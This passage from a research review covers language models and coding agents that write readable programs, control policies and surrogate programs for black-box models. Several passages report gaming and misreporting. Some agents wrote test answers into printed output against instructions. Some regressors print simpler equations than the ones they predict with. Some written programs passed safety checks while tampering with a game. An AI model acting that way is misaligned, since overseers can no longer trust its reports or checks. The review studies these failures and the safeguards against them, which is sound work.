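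| Label computed with SHA-256 | 50.6% | 46% | 50.2% | 50.1% |

The task with ten hidden positions shows why ordinary training struggles. Knowing any nine of the positions gives no information about the label, so a network that improves in small steps gets no signal from finding only some of them. Singhal and colleagues trained a small language model on 100,000 examples of this task. It learned every training example but still scored about 50% on new ones.

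The function SHA-256 scrambles data so thoroughly that a tiny change in the input changes the whole output. The program that produces these labels is short, but a nearly correct guess at it predicts them no better than chance, so the model would have to guess the whole program at once.

The advantage largely disappears on ordinary data. LLM-PV had the best accuracy on one of five tables, which included data on income and diabetes, and came within two points of the best method on the other four. Singhal and colleagues rescaled every column by random amounts so that the model wouldn't recognise the data. This made the test fair, but it may also have kept the model from using the kind of knowledge that helped it with primes.

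### Thousands of small functions

Photographs and essays don't come with fields that a rule can look up. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had language models write functions that compute such fields. Each function, or feature, takes a chess position, picture or text and returns a number. Decision trees then use these numbers to make a prediction through a series of tests, such as whether White's pieces are worth at least three points more than Black's. The result, called a LeaPR model, contains no neural network.

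They tried two ways of getting useful features. In F2, the language model writes ten features at a time. Software trains a set of trees on all the features so far and shows the model which ones mattered most before it writes the next ten. In D-ID3, the model writes features while a single tree grows. Software finds the branch that causes the most errors and shows the model the tests leading to it, usually with some of the examples that end up there. The model then proposes features that might separate those examples. When one branch contained mostly 8s and 5s, for instance, GPT-5 mini wrote a function that counts the loose ends of the pen strokes, since a 5 has more of them than an 8.

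Each method produced up to 1,000 features. The final predictor was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 500 trees. The table shows the most accurate LeaPR model for each task.

| Task | Random forest on raw input | LeaPR | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a chess engine's top move | 14.5% | 33.5% | 30.3% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 95.6% | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| Recognising items of clothing | 88.3% | 88.5% | 90.9% |
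| Detecting AI-written text (F1 score) | not tested | 98.8 | 99.0 |

The chess result is impressive because LeaPR learned from only 200,000 positions, while the network learned from 50 million. But the same kind of network found 58.5% of the moves when trained on 500 million positions, while LeaPR barely improved with more than 200,000. On clothing, the written features added almost nothing to the raw pixels. The language model was not given the pictures in these tests, so it had to guess how something like a T-shirt would appear in a small grey image.

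The training objective also matters. The LeaPR model that best predicted who would win from a given position used features written by GPT-4o mini, but it found the engine's top move only 17.2% of the time.

The features can show that a predictor works for the wrong reasons. The share of curly quotation marks and the amount of text in brackets were among the most important features for detecting AI-written text. Human authors in this collection tended to use only curly or only straight quotation marks, while the AI text often mixed them. A reader can guess from this that the detector will fail if somebody standardises the punctuation.

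Poesia and Sampaio show the same benefit with pictures of birds. Their predictor correctly classified every land bird on a land background, but only 84% of those on a water background. For one of the errors, two of the three most influential features measured vegetation, so the predictor was relying on the background. Reading the features explained this mistake but did not prevent it, which supports the commenter who said that transparency helps people understand failures after they happen.

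Each function is readable on its own, but the whole predictor is much harder to read. A single chess model can use up to 50,000 lines of feature code in addition to its 500 trees, which is too much for anyone to read in search of a backdoor. Poesia and Sampaio found the influential features with SHAP, a statistical method, also used on neural networks, for estimating how much each input contributes to a prediction.

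### Programs printed for a model to read

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how readable a program is by testing whether a language model could predict what it will do from a printed description. They then had coding agents write programs that score well on this test. The intended readers are AI agents that analyse data, not people.

The programs are regressors, which learn from a table to predict a number, such as the price of a house. A regressor has one function that fits it to the data, another that makes predictions and a third that prints the fitted result as text. The agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, starts from a simple regressor and repeats these steps:

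1. Change the code to try a new idea.
2. Fit the regressor to 65 datasets and measure its errors on rows that it hasn't seen.
3. Run 43 readability tests.
4. Record the results and start again.

The prompt told the agents to invent new methods instead of adjusting known ones, and not to stop and ask for permission. Nine runs produced 467 working regressors.

For each readability test, software generates data from a known formula and fits the regressor to it. GPT-4o then receives the regressor's printed text and a question, but can't run the program. For example, GPT-4o may be asked what the regressor *y* = 2.98*x*₀ + 1.97*x*₁ + 0.03*x*₂ + 0.01 predicts when *x*₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, and the correct answer is 5.97. Other questions are about which input matters most, or which input value would produce a given output. The readability score is the share of questions that GPT-4o answers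 correctly. The scores below come from another 157 tests that Singh and colleagues kept hidden from the agents.

They also ranked all the regressors by error, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. TabPFN ranked 0.16 but scored only 17% for readability. Ordinary linear regression scored 69% for readability but ranked 0.60 or worse. Claude Code's HingeEBM seemed to combine low error with readability, ranking 0.19 and scoring 71%.

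HingeEBM achieves this partly by leaving things out of the printed text. It first fits a formula made of straight segments. If that misses enough of the pattern, it fits a more complicated predictor to the remaining errors. Its predictions use both parts, but it prints only a simplified version of the first. In one example, the true effect of *x*₂ was 1.5 per unit above zero and 0.3 below, but HingeEBM printed a single slope of 1.54. When *x*₂ is −1 and the other inputs are 0, the printed equation gives −1.65, while the true value is −0.3. The heading also calls the method "Ridge Regression", which is a different technique.

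The printed equation is therefore a surrogate for the program that makes the predictions. An agent or person may understand the equation perfectly and still be wrong about the predictions. At least three more of the ten regressors that Singh and colleagues selected for their published library print something simpler than what they use to predict. One of these, TeacherStudentRuleSpline, has the highest readability score of the ten, 80%.

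Some agents cheated more openly by writing the test answers into the printed text, which the prompt forbade. Codex did this most noticeably at its highest effort setting. These regressors scored much lower on the hidden tests, which exposed the cheating. Among the other regressors, scores on the two sets of tests were fairly well correlated (0.65).

Singh and colleagues then gave the ten regressors to four AI agents and had them analyse the 13 datasets in BLADE, a benchmark that includes analyses by human experts. GPT-4o compared the agents' work with the experts' and graded it from 1 to 10.

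| Agent | Standard tools | With the new regressors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

The grades rose in 51 of the 52 combinations of agent and dataset. To check whether merely recommending a package helps, Singh and colleagues also pointed agents to two existing packages of readable models. This barely changed the Copilot agents' grades and improved Codex's by less than 3%.

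Judging by GPT-4o's grades, the new regressors clearly help agents write better analyses. On a mortgage dataset, HingeEBM's printed numbers made a small effect of the applicant's gender easier to notice, and the grade of Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. But a good grade doesn't show that the printed equation matches the predictor.

### Whether people can read them too

Singh and colleagues leave open how well their score reflects readability for people. The score also depends on which model reads the text. With GPT-5.4 in place of GPT-4o, HingeEBM scored 50% on the 43 original tests. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text didn't contain the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. When the agents optimised for GPT-5.4 from the start, their best regressors scored up to 73%, only slightly better than ordinary linear regression at 69%. *Limitations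 of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns more generally that language models in such tests can bypass the explanation they are supposed to use.

*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary code confuses people and language models in similar ways. The researchers recorded programmers' brain activity while they read clean and confusing code, and compared it with how unexpected the code was to a language model.

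How understandable code is also depends on the person reading it. Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, gave language models questions about Java code that 63 developers and students had answered in an earlier study. They also checked whether a model's repeated summaries of the same code agreed with each other. The models' understanding was closest to that of professional developers, and the match with students was notably weaker. Telling a model to answer as a student didn't reliably improve the match. Models are probably even worse stand-ins for a patient or a loan applicant who has never programmed.

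Misleading names may affect models and experienced readers differently. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) compared how well small language models and 50 students predicted the output of short functions. When the functions and variables had plausible but wrong names, the best model's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 51.8%, while the most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40.5% to 55.6%. The rise may be due to chance, since this group was only a fraction of the 50 students.

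Le and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length had trouble with roughly the same functions as the students did. Models trained only to follow instructions or write code showed almost no such relationship. The models had at most about 8 billion weights, so the result may not hold for larger ones. But GPT-4o, the reader in most of Singh and colleagues' tests, is not a reasoning model either. Giving people the same printed texts and the same 157 questions would directly test whether they can read the new regressors.

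## Having coding agents write, repair and regenerate control programs

The program for choosing founders evaluates each profile once and separately, whereas a programmatic policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation for the next one. This makes a good policy harder to write, but a simulator can run the policy thousands of times and measure how well it performs.

Researchers usually obtain policies by training a neural network with reinforcement learning. In 2018, Verma and colleagues introduced PIRL, which trains a neural policy and then uses it to guide a search for a program in a small special-purpose language. That year, Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, which turns neural policies into decision trees that are easier to verify. Coding agents now write policies in ordinary Python, usually without imitating a neural network.

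### The write-test-revise loop

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write policies for two games set in a small grid world. In one of them, Cleanup, ten players earn a point for every apple they collect. Apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and each use of the cleaning beam costs a point, so every player would rather leave the cleaning to someone else. All ten run the same program, which can treat them differently because it knows each player's number. The loop works as follows:

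1. A language model writes a Python function that takes the state of the game and a player's number and returns an action.
2. Software converts the code into a syntax tree, a map of its structure, and rejects it if the tree contains forbidden operations such as opening files or using the network.
3. The program plays for 50 steps. This smoke test catches code that crashes.
4. If the program fails either check, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to three times.
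5. The program plays full games of 1,000 steps from five random seeds (starting points), and software records the results.
6. The model receives the program and its results and writes a new version.

Gallego writes the update as

*π*ₖ₊₁ = *M*(*p*, *q*(*π*ₖ, *F*ₖ)).

Here *π*ₖ is the current program and *F*ₖ is the feedback from its evaluation. The function *q* combines them into a prompt, *p* is a fixed set of instructions, and *M* is the language model. The model's weights never change, so all the improvement comes from changes to the program's text, which people can read.

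Passing the checks in steps 2 and 3 does little to show that a program is safe, since Gallego found that programs written to cheat could pass both and still tamper with the game.

One version of the loop gave the model only the average reward. Another added four measures: the total reward per step (efficiency), how equally the players shared it, how late in the game they were still finding apples, and how many players stayed in the game. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, efficiency in the game Cleanup reached 2.75 with the extra measures and 1.79 without them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reached 1.37 with them and 1.14 without. In the other game, Gathering, the extra measures made almost no difference.

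Gallego explains that a low reward in Cleanup can have two opposite causes. If too few players clean, the apples stop growing, and if too many clean, the players lose more reward by cleaning than they gain. The average reward may be the same in both cases, so the model can't use it alone to determine whether more or fewer players should clean. Gallego calls this feedback aliasing. The extra measures distinguish the two cases, because too little cleaning makes the apples run out and too much makes the rewards unequal.

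The programs fit this explanation. One program written from the reward alone used fixed thresholds that let only four of the ten players ever clean. With the extra measures, the model wrote a program that assigned more cleaners as the waste increased. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because each setting had only three runs and the results overlapped (1.16 to 2.57 without the extra measures, 1.44 to 3.49 with them).

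*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of having GPT-4o write programs to land a simulated spacecraft, each with about 45 calls to the model. One method described how landings had failed and gave hints about the task. It succeeded in 40% of landings, compared with 22% and 16% for the other two. The hints may account for part of the difference.

### A better Pong player after one revision

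*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) used the loop on six Atari games. Separate software turned each frame into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs without being told how the objects behave. After each game, it read a record of the play and revised its program. One run on all six games took 120 model calls.

In Pong, one of its programs moved the paddle towards the ball's current position, kept arriving late and lost by 8 points. The model then made two changes, shown here in simplified form:

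```python
def policy(ball, paddle):
    target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy   # before: ball.y
    if paddle.y < target - 4:       # before: 8
        return "down"
    if paddle.y > target + 4:       # before: 8
        return "up"
    return "noop"                   # do nothing
```

The program now aims the paddle at where the ball will be five frames later and tolerates a smaller error. This version won its first game by 18 points. The model needed seven calls and 25,312 steps of play to reach this result.

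Ahmed and colleagues compared the programs with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. After 20 million steps, PPO's neural networks were better at Pong, Breakout and Freeway, while the programs were better at Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. Each program's score is its best from 20 games, so some of it may be luck.

Many revisions made the programs worse. In 72% of the games, the program scored below the best one so far in its run, and in 28% the score fell by more than a quarter from the previous game. None of the programs crashed, so a smoke test would not have caught the bad revisions. The system therefore saved the best program, which typically appeared around the fifth game.

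### Leaving the numbers to a search

The 5 and the 4 in the Pong program are guesses. Language models are better at writing rules than at choosing such numbers. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) therefore had a small Qwen model write each program and used a search procedure to set its numbers, as with the cutoffs in the Bongard puzzles. This raised the reward from 533 to 591 on a simple pendulum task and from 33.8 to 152.5 on a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot.

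Separating a program's rules from its numbers also helps when the environment changes. Ahmed and colleagues took three programs for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, and altered the physics in eight ways. All three programs survived stronger gravity, air resistance and narrower gaps without changes. In five cases a program failed, and refitting only its numbers restored full survival in three of them. Refitting was not enough when gravity pulled upwards, because the program then needs different rules.

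### Agents that run their own experiments

More capable agents decide for themselves what to test. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, could read the simulator's source code while it wrote a policy, but the finished program received only the observations that a neural policy would get. On 15 of 16 tasks, the programs outperformed a neural network trained by ordinary trial and error.

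They also needed far less practice. The table shows how many simulator steps each approach took to reach a set level of performance.

| Task | Fastest neural method | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a key and opening a door | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| Three StarCraft units against five | 1,617,569 | 19,409 |
| Landing a spacecraft without wind | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Walking on two legs | 633,333 | 529,773 |

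These figures leave out the cost of running GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. They also don't count what the model had already learned about such games in training, whereas the neural policies had to learn each task from practice.

Agents without access to the source code still beat the trial-and-error networks on 15 of the 16 tasks, so access was not the main advantage. Compared with agents that had access, they did worse on eight tasks, better on three and equally well on five.

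The programs' tactics are often easy to read. In one StarCraft battle, a long-range unit retreats when an enemy fighter comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if it has just fired. This lets it shoot, step back and shoot again. Across four battles, the programs lost 35% of their units on average, compared with 84% for the neural method QMIX.

The spacecraft task shows how quickly this approach has improved. In January 2026, Guo and colleagues reported that their best GPT-4o program, which took about 200 model calls, landed 70% of the time, compared with 60% for PPO. But its average reward was 144, compared with PPO's 214, because its failed attempts scored poorly. By November, programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 290 on a version of the task with continuous engine control, where PPO averaged 228.

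Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, set agents 28 simulated robot tasks, such as packing parts onto a rack or retrieving a block from behind others. Each agent had $20 of model usage and could experiment with the simulator, but in the main tests it couldn't see the source code. The researchers then froze the program and tested it on 100 new instances of the task. On the 16 tasks for which a hand-engineered planner existed, the average success rates were:

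| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hand-engineered planners | 47% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 82% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 95% |

The programs written by Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra also needed much less computation time than the planners, about 2.1 and 0.5 seconds per instance compared with 29.

The agents designed useful experiments. In one task, Opus 5 wrote a model of the robot's arm from memory, but the simulator didn't report the position of the robot's hand. So the agent had the robot hold a cube, whose position the agent could see, and moved the arm. It used the results to correct its model, which cut the error from 38.9 to 1.8 millimetres.

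Merler and colleagues also gave Opus 5 the source code and the same budget, but it received only fixed error reports and could not run its own tests. It succeeded on 28% of instances across all 28 tasks, compared with 84% for the full agent with source code. Extended reasoning was also off in the restricted version, so the ability to run tests may not explain the whole gap.

### Where neural policies still win

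In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, at least one neural method beat the programs on 4 of the 16 tasks. These were two walking tasks, a communication task and a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine.

The programs did worst at precise movement when the agents had only recorded data to work from. They averaged 59.9 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 80.6 for the best neural method. On six datasets for a robot hand, they averaged 17.4, compared with 34.8 for a network that simply imitated the recordings.

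Some of these programs are hardly more readable than a neural network. Given ten recordings of a running robot, the agent wrote a program that chooses an action by statistically comparing the current state with recorded ones. The program matched the recordings' average score, but its code contains no rule for running that anyone could inspect.

Robot tasks with many loose objects also remain difficult. When GPT-6 Astra had no access to source code, its programs succeeded on 3% of instances in one of Merler and colleagues' sweeping tasks and 14% in a task that required moving many small objects between trays. The comparison didn't include neural policies, so it doesn't show whether they would do better.

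### When to regenerate a program

A program may need a new version when the data or the task changes, when it fails in use, or when a model that writes better programs is released.

Zhang and colleagues tested regeneration by changing the task and letting the agent revise its program once, without running it. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Change | Old program | Revised program |
|---|---|---|
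| Key-and-door task with a view of 5×5 squares instead of 7×7 | 0% | 100% |
| Moving obstacles on a smaller grid with random starts | 15.3% | 100% |
| Ten marines against eleven, instead of eight against nine | Could not run | 94.3% |
| 27 marines against 30 | Could not run | 0% |
| Eight marines against nine, with a wider view | 97.7% | 71.3% |

On the grid tasks, one revision restored a success rate of at least 98.7% in every case. The StarCraft results were much less reliable. In the last row, keeping the old program would have been better, and a few test games would probably have shown that.

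### What must stay fixed

The agent should not be able to change the specification, the tests or the final evaluation. Otherwise it could make a bad program pass by weakening a test.

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) used this separation in a more ambitious experiment. A coding agent rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions that another model used to write policies for Cleanup and Gathering. The agent could not change the simulator, the evaluation or the code that checked the programs. It kept a change if the score improved on a separate set of seeds and otherwise restored the old files. Of 100 logged iterations, the agent kept 47 and discarded 46, and the other 7 were baselines. In 11 of the discarded iterations, too many rounds of revision had spoiled a policy that already worked.

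A fixed specification can still be bad. When the goal in the game Cleanup was to maximise total reward, the same players always did the cleaning, and with Gemini the worst-off player finished with an average of −211 points. When the goal was to maximise the worst-off player's reward, the agent usually told the model to make players take turns. The worst-off player finished with 290 points, and efficiency fell only from 3.20 to 3.16. More revision towards the first goal would not have made the game fair, because that goal did not include fairness.

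Ahmed and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated humanoid. The task rewards the humanoid at every step for staying upright, and its program scored better than two other methods even though the humanoid typically ended up 44 centimetres behind where it started.

The final evaluation should also be hidden from the agent. Zhang and colleagues withheld its results, and Merler and colleagues checked afterwards that no agent had practised on the test instances. In Gallego's experiment, the agent saw the score on the separate seeds after every iteration and used it to decide what to keep. Its choices could come to suit those seeds, so a fair final score would need new seeds.

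### Comparing the old and new versions

Chance can easily make one version look better than another. In Gallego's experiment, identical settings could give the worst-off player 295 points or 100, depending on the seeds. The agent responded by increasing the number of test seeds from 5 to as many as 12.

It also helps to run the versions on the same instances and compare which ones each solves. Merler and colleagues asked the agents to save every version before testing it, and later ran the saved versions on the 100 held-out instances. In one task, the robot has to fetch a block that other blocks obstruct, but sometimes there is a suitable block on another table. One revision sent the robot to the other table if it couldn't grasp the first block. The success rate rose from 15% to 56%, and the revised version still solved every instance that the previous one had solved.

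Later revisions raised the success rate to 83%, but the robot could still hardly ever retrieve an obstructed block. The program now solved all 80 instances that had an alternative block, but only 3 of the 20 that did not.

### Why a new version needs a new review

A reviewer approves a particular program, and even a small edit can change what it does. In Zhang and colleagues' walking task, the first program made the robot fall over. After the agent lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules, the robot stayed upright until time ran out. An equally small edit could break a working program.

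A higher score doesn't guarantee that the new code is correct either. Suppose an agent rewrites the shop's returns function for Christmas and accidentally drops the exception for faulty items. If the test cases include few late returns of faulty items, the new function may still score very well. The earlier reviewer approved code that contained the exception, so that approval doesn't cover the new version. Someone has to rerun all the tests and any proofs, and read the changed lines and everything that depends on them.

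If the agent starts again from scratch, the new program may work in an entirely different way. Merler and colleagues ran each agent five times on every task with the same instructions. When the task was to put cubes on a shelf, the success rates of Opus 5's programs ranged from 0% to 100%. The worst one never identified which shelf to use. GPT-6 Astra's programs all reached at least 98% on that task, but they ranged from 15% to 100% when the task was to get cubes into a drawer. The 15% program swept the cubes, while the best one picked them up.

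Gallego's independent runs were more alike. All four runs that aimed to help the worst-off player introduced some way of sharing the cleaning, and three of them had the players take turns. But programs with the same strategy can still behave differently in rare situations, so they still need review.

### Whether programs stay readable

There is little direct evidence on whether programs stay readable after many revisions. Guo and colleagues say that extending their search from 45 to 200 model calls shortened the program from 80 lines to 59. But their table gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search, so the program may have grown instead, and length is a poor measure of readability anyway.

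Some of the published programs contain code or comments that could mislead a reader. The Flappy Bird program, which took 20 model calls to produce, checks the bird's speed in three places where the bird does nothing whatever the result. The Pong program predicts the ball's position 5 frames ahead, but the prediction is labeled in a comment as 10 frames.

Tuning a program's numbers by search can make this worse. All of Bosio and colleagues' best programs have fewer than 35 lines, but one that catches a ball in a cup applies a correction only if the distance between them is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the condition is always true. Presumably the model wrote a sensible threshold and the search then lowered it because always applying the correction worked better. In their program for a running robot, the variable `vel`, short for velocity, holds positions, according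 to the program's description of its inputs.

Bosio and colleagues point out that people could simplify such programs further by working out what the variables represent and what values they can take. An agent could do this too, but the simplified program would also need testing and review.

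## Recovering a program from a model's answers alone

Many organisations rely on a model they can neither replace nor inspect. A bank may rent a credit model that returns only a score, and most users of a commercial language model can only send it text and read the reply. To find out what rule such a model follows, an analyst has to infer it from the model's answers.

The work runs in a loop:

1. Send the model some inputs and record its answers.
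2. Write a surrogate program that gives the same answers.
3. Run the program and the model on fresh inputs and count how often they agree.
4. Look for inputs on which they may differ, query the model there, and revise the program.

The analyst needs new test inputs for each pass through the loop, because inputs already used to correct the program can no longer test it.

### What an agreement rate depends on

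In symbols, the agreement rate of a program *f* with a model *M* is

*A*(*f*) = Pr[*f*(*x*) = *M*(*x*)],

where the input *x* comes at random from some population of inputs. Nobody can usually try the whole population, so the analyst estimates the rate from a sample.

The choice of population can greatly change the agreement rate. Suppose the shop's model accepts 95% of requested returns. A function that accepts everything then agrees with the model 95% of the time, although it contains no rule. On a sample with equal numbers of accepted and refused returns, its agreement rate drops to 50%. An agreement rate therefore means little without the rate for the best constant answer on the same population.

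Randomness in a model's answers limits how closely a program can match them. If a language model gives its most common answer to each question 90% of the time, a program that always gives the same answer to the same question can match at most about 90% of the model's answers. The other 10% aren't evidence that the program is missing a rule. Analysts can estimate this limit by asking the model each question several times.

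Exact matches are the wrong test when the model returns a number, such as a risk of 23.7%. Researchers then often use

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*M*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))² / Σ(*M*(*x*) − *m*)²,

where *m* is the model's average output. A perfect surrogate has an *R*² of 1, and a program that always returns *m* has an *R*² of 0.

### Rediscovering hidden programs

For a student project at Stanford, *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang trained small language models to write surrogate programs. Most of their targets were ordinary Python functions, which stood in for language models because a function can always be matched exactly by a program. For example, one function returns the winner of a rock-paper-scissors game, and another returns the season for a given month. They hid the function names and disguised the output labels, so the models had to infer each rule from the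 function's behaviour.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 1.5 billion weights, received examples of each function's inputs and outputs. It was trained with reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for programs that reproduced more of the examples. Its average pass rate, which Tey and Jiang call the agreement rate, rose from 0.64 at best to 0.91. In the other experiment, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, was told only the types of the inputs and outputs and had to choose its own queries over up to five turns. It scored 0.28 before training and 0.61 afterwards.

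| Hidden function | Examples supplied, after training | Own queries, before training | Own queries, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season for a month | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| FizzBuzz, a counting game | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Looking up a value in a dictionary | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Letter grade for a mark | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

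Tey and Jiang attribute the gap between 0.91 and 0.61 to the difficulty of choosing good queries. That is probably part of it, but the two experiments also used different models and training. Qwen seems to have been trained on the 11 test functions, with eight attempts at each in up to 100 rounds, whereas Llama was trained on 96 other functions. The table also gives Qwen's best score.

The rise from 0.28 to 0.61 is better evidence, because both scores come from the same model, before and after training. The trained model tried more edge cases, such as zero, negative numbers and empty lists. It also kept improving its program for longer, and found its best version in the fourth or fifth turn for 8 of the 11 functions.

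Letter grades were hard in both experiments. The models tended to find the right structure, a series of cutoffs, but put the cutoffs in the wrong places, for instance at 90 instead of 93. Random marks rarely fall in such a small gap, so they seldom expose the error. Well-chosen queries can find a cutoff among 16 whole marks in four tries, because each query halves the remaining range.

### Two rules recovered from Gemini

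Tey and Jiang also tried their method on a real language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave it the cost, floor area and distance to school of various houses and asked whether to buy each one. The recovered program, with clearer names, is:

```python
def recommend(cost, square_feet, school_distance):
    if cost < 150000 and square_feet > 1000 and school_distance > 0.2:
        return "yes"
    return "no"
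```

The program agreed with Gemini on 87 of 100 new, randomly generated houses. Anyone can read it in seconds, and it implies something specific and slightly odd, that Gemini turns down houses very close to a school.

The program may get the other 13% wrong because its thresholds are a little off, as with the letter grades. Gemini may also trade the three qualities off against each other, accepting a higher price for a much bigger house, which three separate cutoffs can't express. Or it may answer inconsistently on borderline houses. An analyst could tell these explanations apart by sending Gemini the 13 houses again. If its answer for a house changes, randomness explains at least part of the mismatch. If the answer stays the same, the program has a wrong threshold or lacks a rule, and the analyst can vary one quality at a time to find out which.

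Tey and Jiang report no such follow-up, nor how often Gemini's answer was yes. If most of the random houses cost more than 150,000, a program that always returns "no" might have done nearly as well. The odd condition about the school also needs its own test, using pairs of houses that differ only in their distance from the school.

The other question asked Gemini to pick its favourite of two numbers. The recovered program always returns the second one, and it agreed with Gemini in 72% of cases. The baseline is clearer here, because such a program would match about half the time if order made no difference. The 72 matches in 100 are therefore good evidence that Gemini favours the second position.

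But the program is incomplete, since Gemini chose the first number in more than a quarter of the pairs. It may favor certain numbers strongly enough to override the effect of their position, or choose at random with a bias towards the second. Repeating each pair in both orders would distinguish these possibilities. If Gemini picks 7 over 12 in either order, the program is missing a preference for certain numbers.

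### Choosing the next query

Most answers to random queries reveal little about which candidate program is correct. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs still passes 100 random tests 37% of the time. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, therefore pick the query that should best distinguish the remaining candidates.

A language model first proposes programs that fit the examples so far, and its own probabilities indicate how plausible each one is. Software runs the programs on a sample of inputs and groups those that give the same outputs throughout. It then chooses the input with the highest expected information gain. Since every program gives one fixed output for each input, the gain in bits is

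*G*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) log₂ *p*(*y*|*x*),

where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the combined probability of the programs that return *y* for input *x*.

Suppose an analyst thinks the shop's model accepts unopened parcels for 14, 21, 30 or 60 days, and considers these four candidate programs equally likely. The analyst learns nothing by asking about a parcel returned after 10 days, because all four programs accept it. Asking about day 45 yields 0.81 bits on average, since only the 60-day program accepts the parcel. Asking about day 25 yields a full bit, because two programs accept the parcel and two refuse it. One more query can then identify the right program.

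The number of queries depends on how plausible the right program seemed at the start. If its group had a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each answer provides at least one bit of information, the search ends after at most nine queries. The search can still end with the wrong program if a group that seemed more plausible matches all the answers.

Chan and Cotterell stop querying when one group of programs has more than half the probability. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) stops only when no further question could distinguish the remaining programs. This stricter condition takes more queries, but it avoids stopping while a rival program could still have 49% of the probability.

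Chan and Cotterell's method beat an agent that relied on the language model alone by up to 22 percentage points on CodeARC, a benchmark of hidden functions, with up to 10.5 fewer examples. The language model's poorly calibrated probabilities limited the method's accuracy. The method also assumes that the target always gives the same output for the same input, because it eliminates every program that contradicts an answer. If the target is itself a language model, one erratic reply could eliminate the best candidate.

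Choosing its own queries helps a model in ways beyond providing better data. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, had GPT-4o work out hidden programs, equations and rules for strings of letters. In one case, the rule was some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o tried strings that broke this rule in different ways, saw the system reject them, and then confirmed its hypothesis with ABCC.

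GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries than when it only saw random examples. When Geng and colleagues gave the same queries and answers to a fresh copy of the model that hadn't chosen them, the copy did worse than the original. They conclude that part of the benefit comes from the model testing its own hypothesis. Of 20 sampled failures to identify hidden programs without queries, 17 involved needlessly complicated hypotheses.

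Making GPT-4o write its current hypothesis as Python between queries lowered its score on these programs from 43.4 to 19.2, while free-form analysis raised it to 50.8. GPT-4o is an old model, and current coding agents are far better at Python, so this result may no longer hold.

### Formulas in a fixed form

A surrogate can be a formula instead of free-form code. Researchers fix the formula's form in advance and fill in only its numbers.

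In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) recovered a formula for kidney function from language models' answers. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A 2009 equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, an adjustment medical societies have since rejected. Han and colleagues invented 20,000 patients, asked three language models to estimate each one's kidney function, and fitted a formula of the same form as the 2009 equation to the answers.

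The multiplier for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4's estimates were therefore about 15% higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical white patients. All three models are old, but the method is useful because it expresses the bias as a single number that anyone can compare with the rejected equation.

The formula's fixed form also hides other behaviour from anyone who sees only the formula. The language models' estimates clustered around certain values, but the formula produced a smooth spread and has no term that could represent the clusters.

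### An audit of 32 stroke models

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) is the most thorough test of a language model as an auditor. Liu and Yang trained the audited models, which were conventional predictors and not language models, on data from a large stroke trial. Each model used 25 facts about a patient to predict one of two outcomes: death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model for each outcome, then made three copies of each of these eight clean models and planted one flaw in every copy, which brought the total to 32.

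The models return log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk. For a patient with a 20% risk, adding 1 to the log-odds raises the risk to about 40%, and subtracting 1 lowers it to about 8%. The planted flaws were of three kinds:

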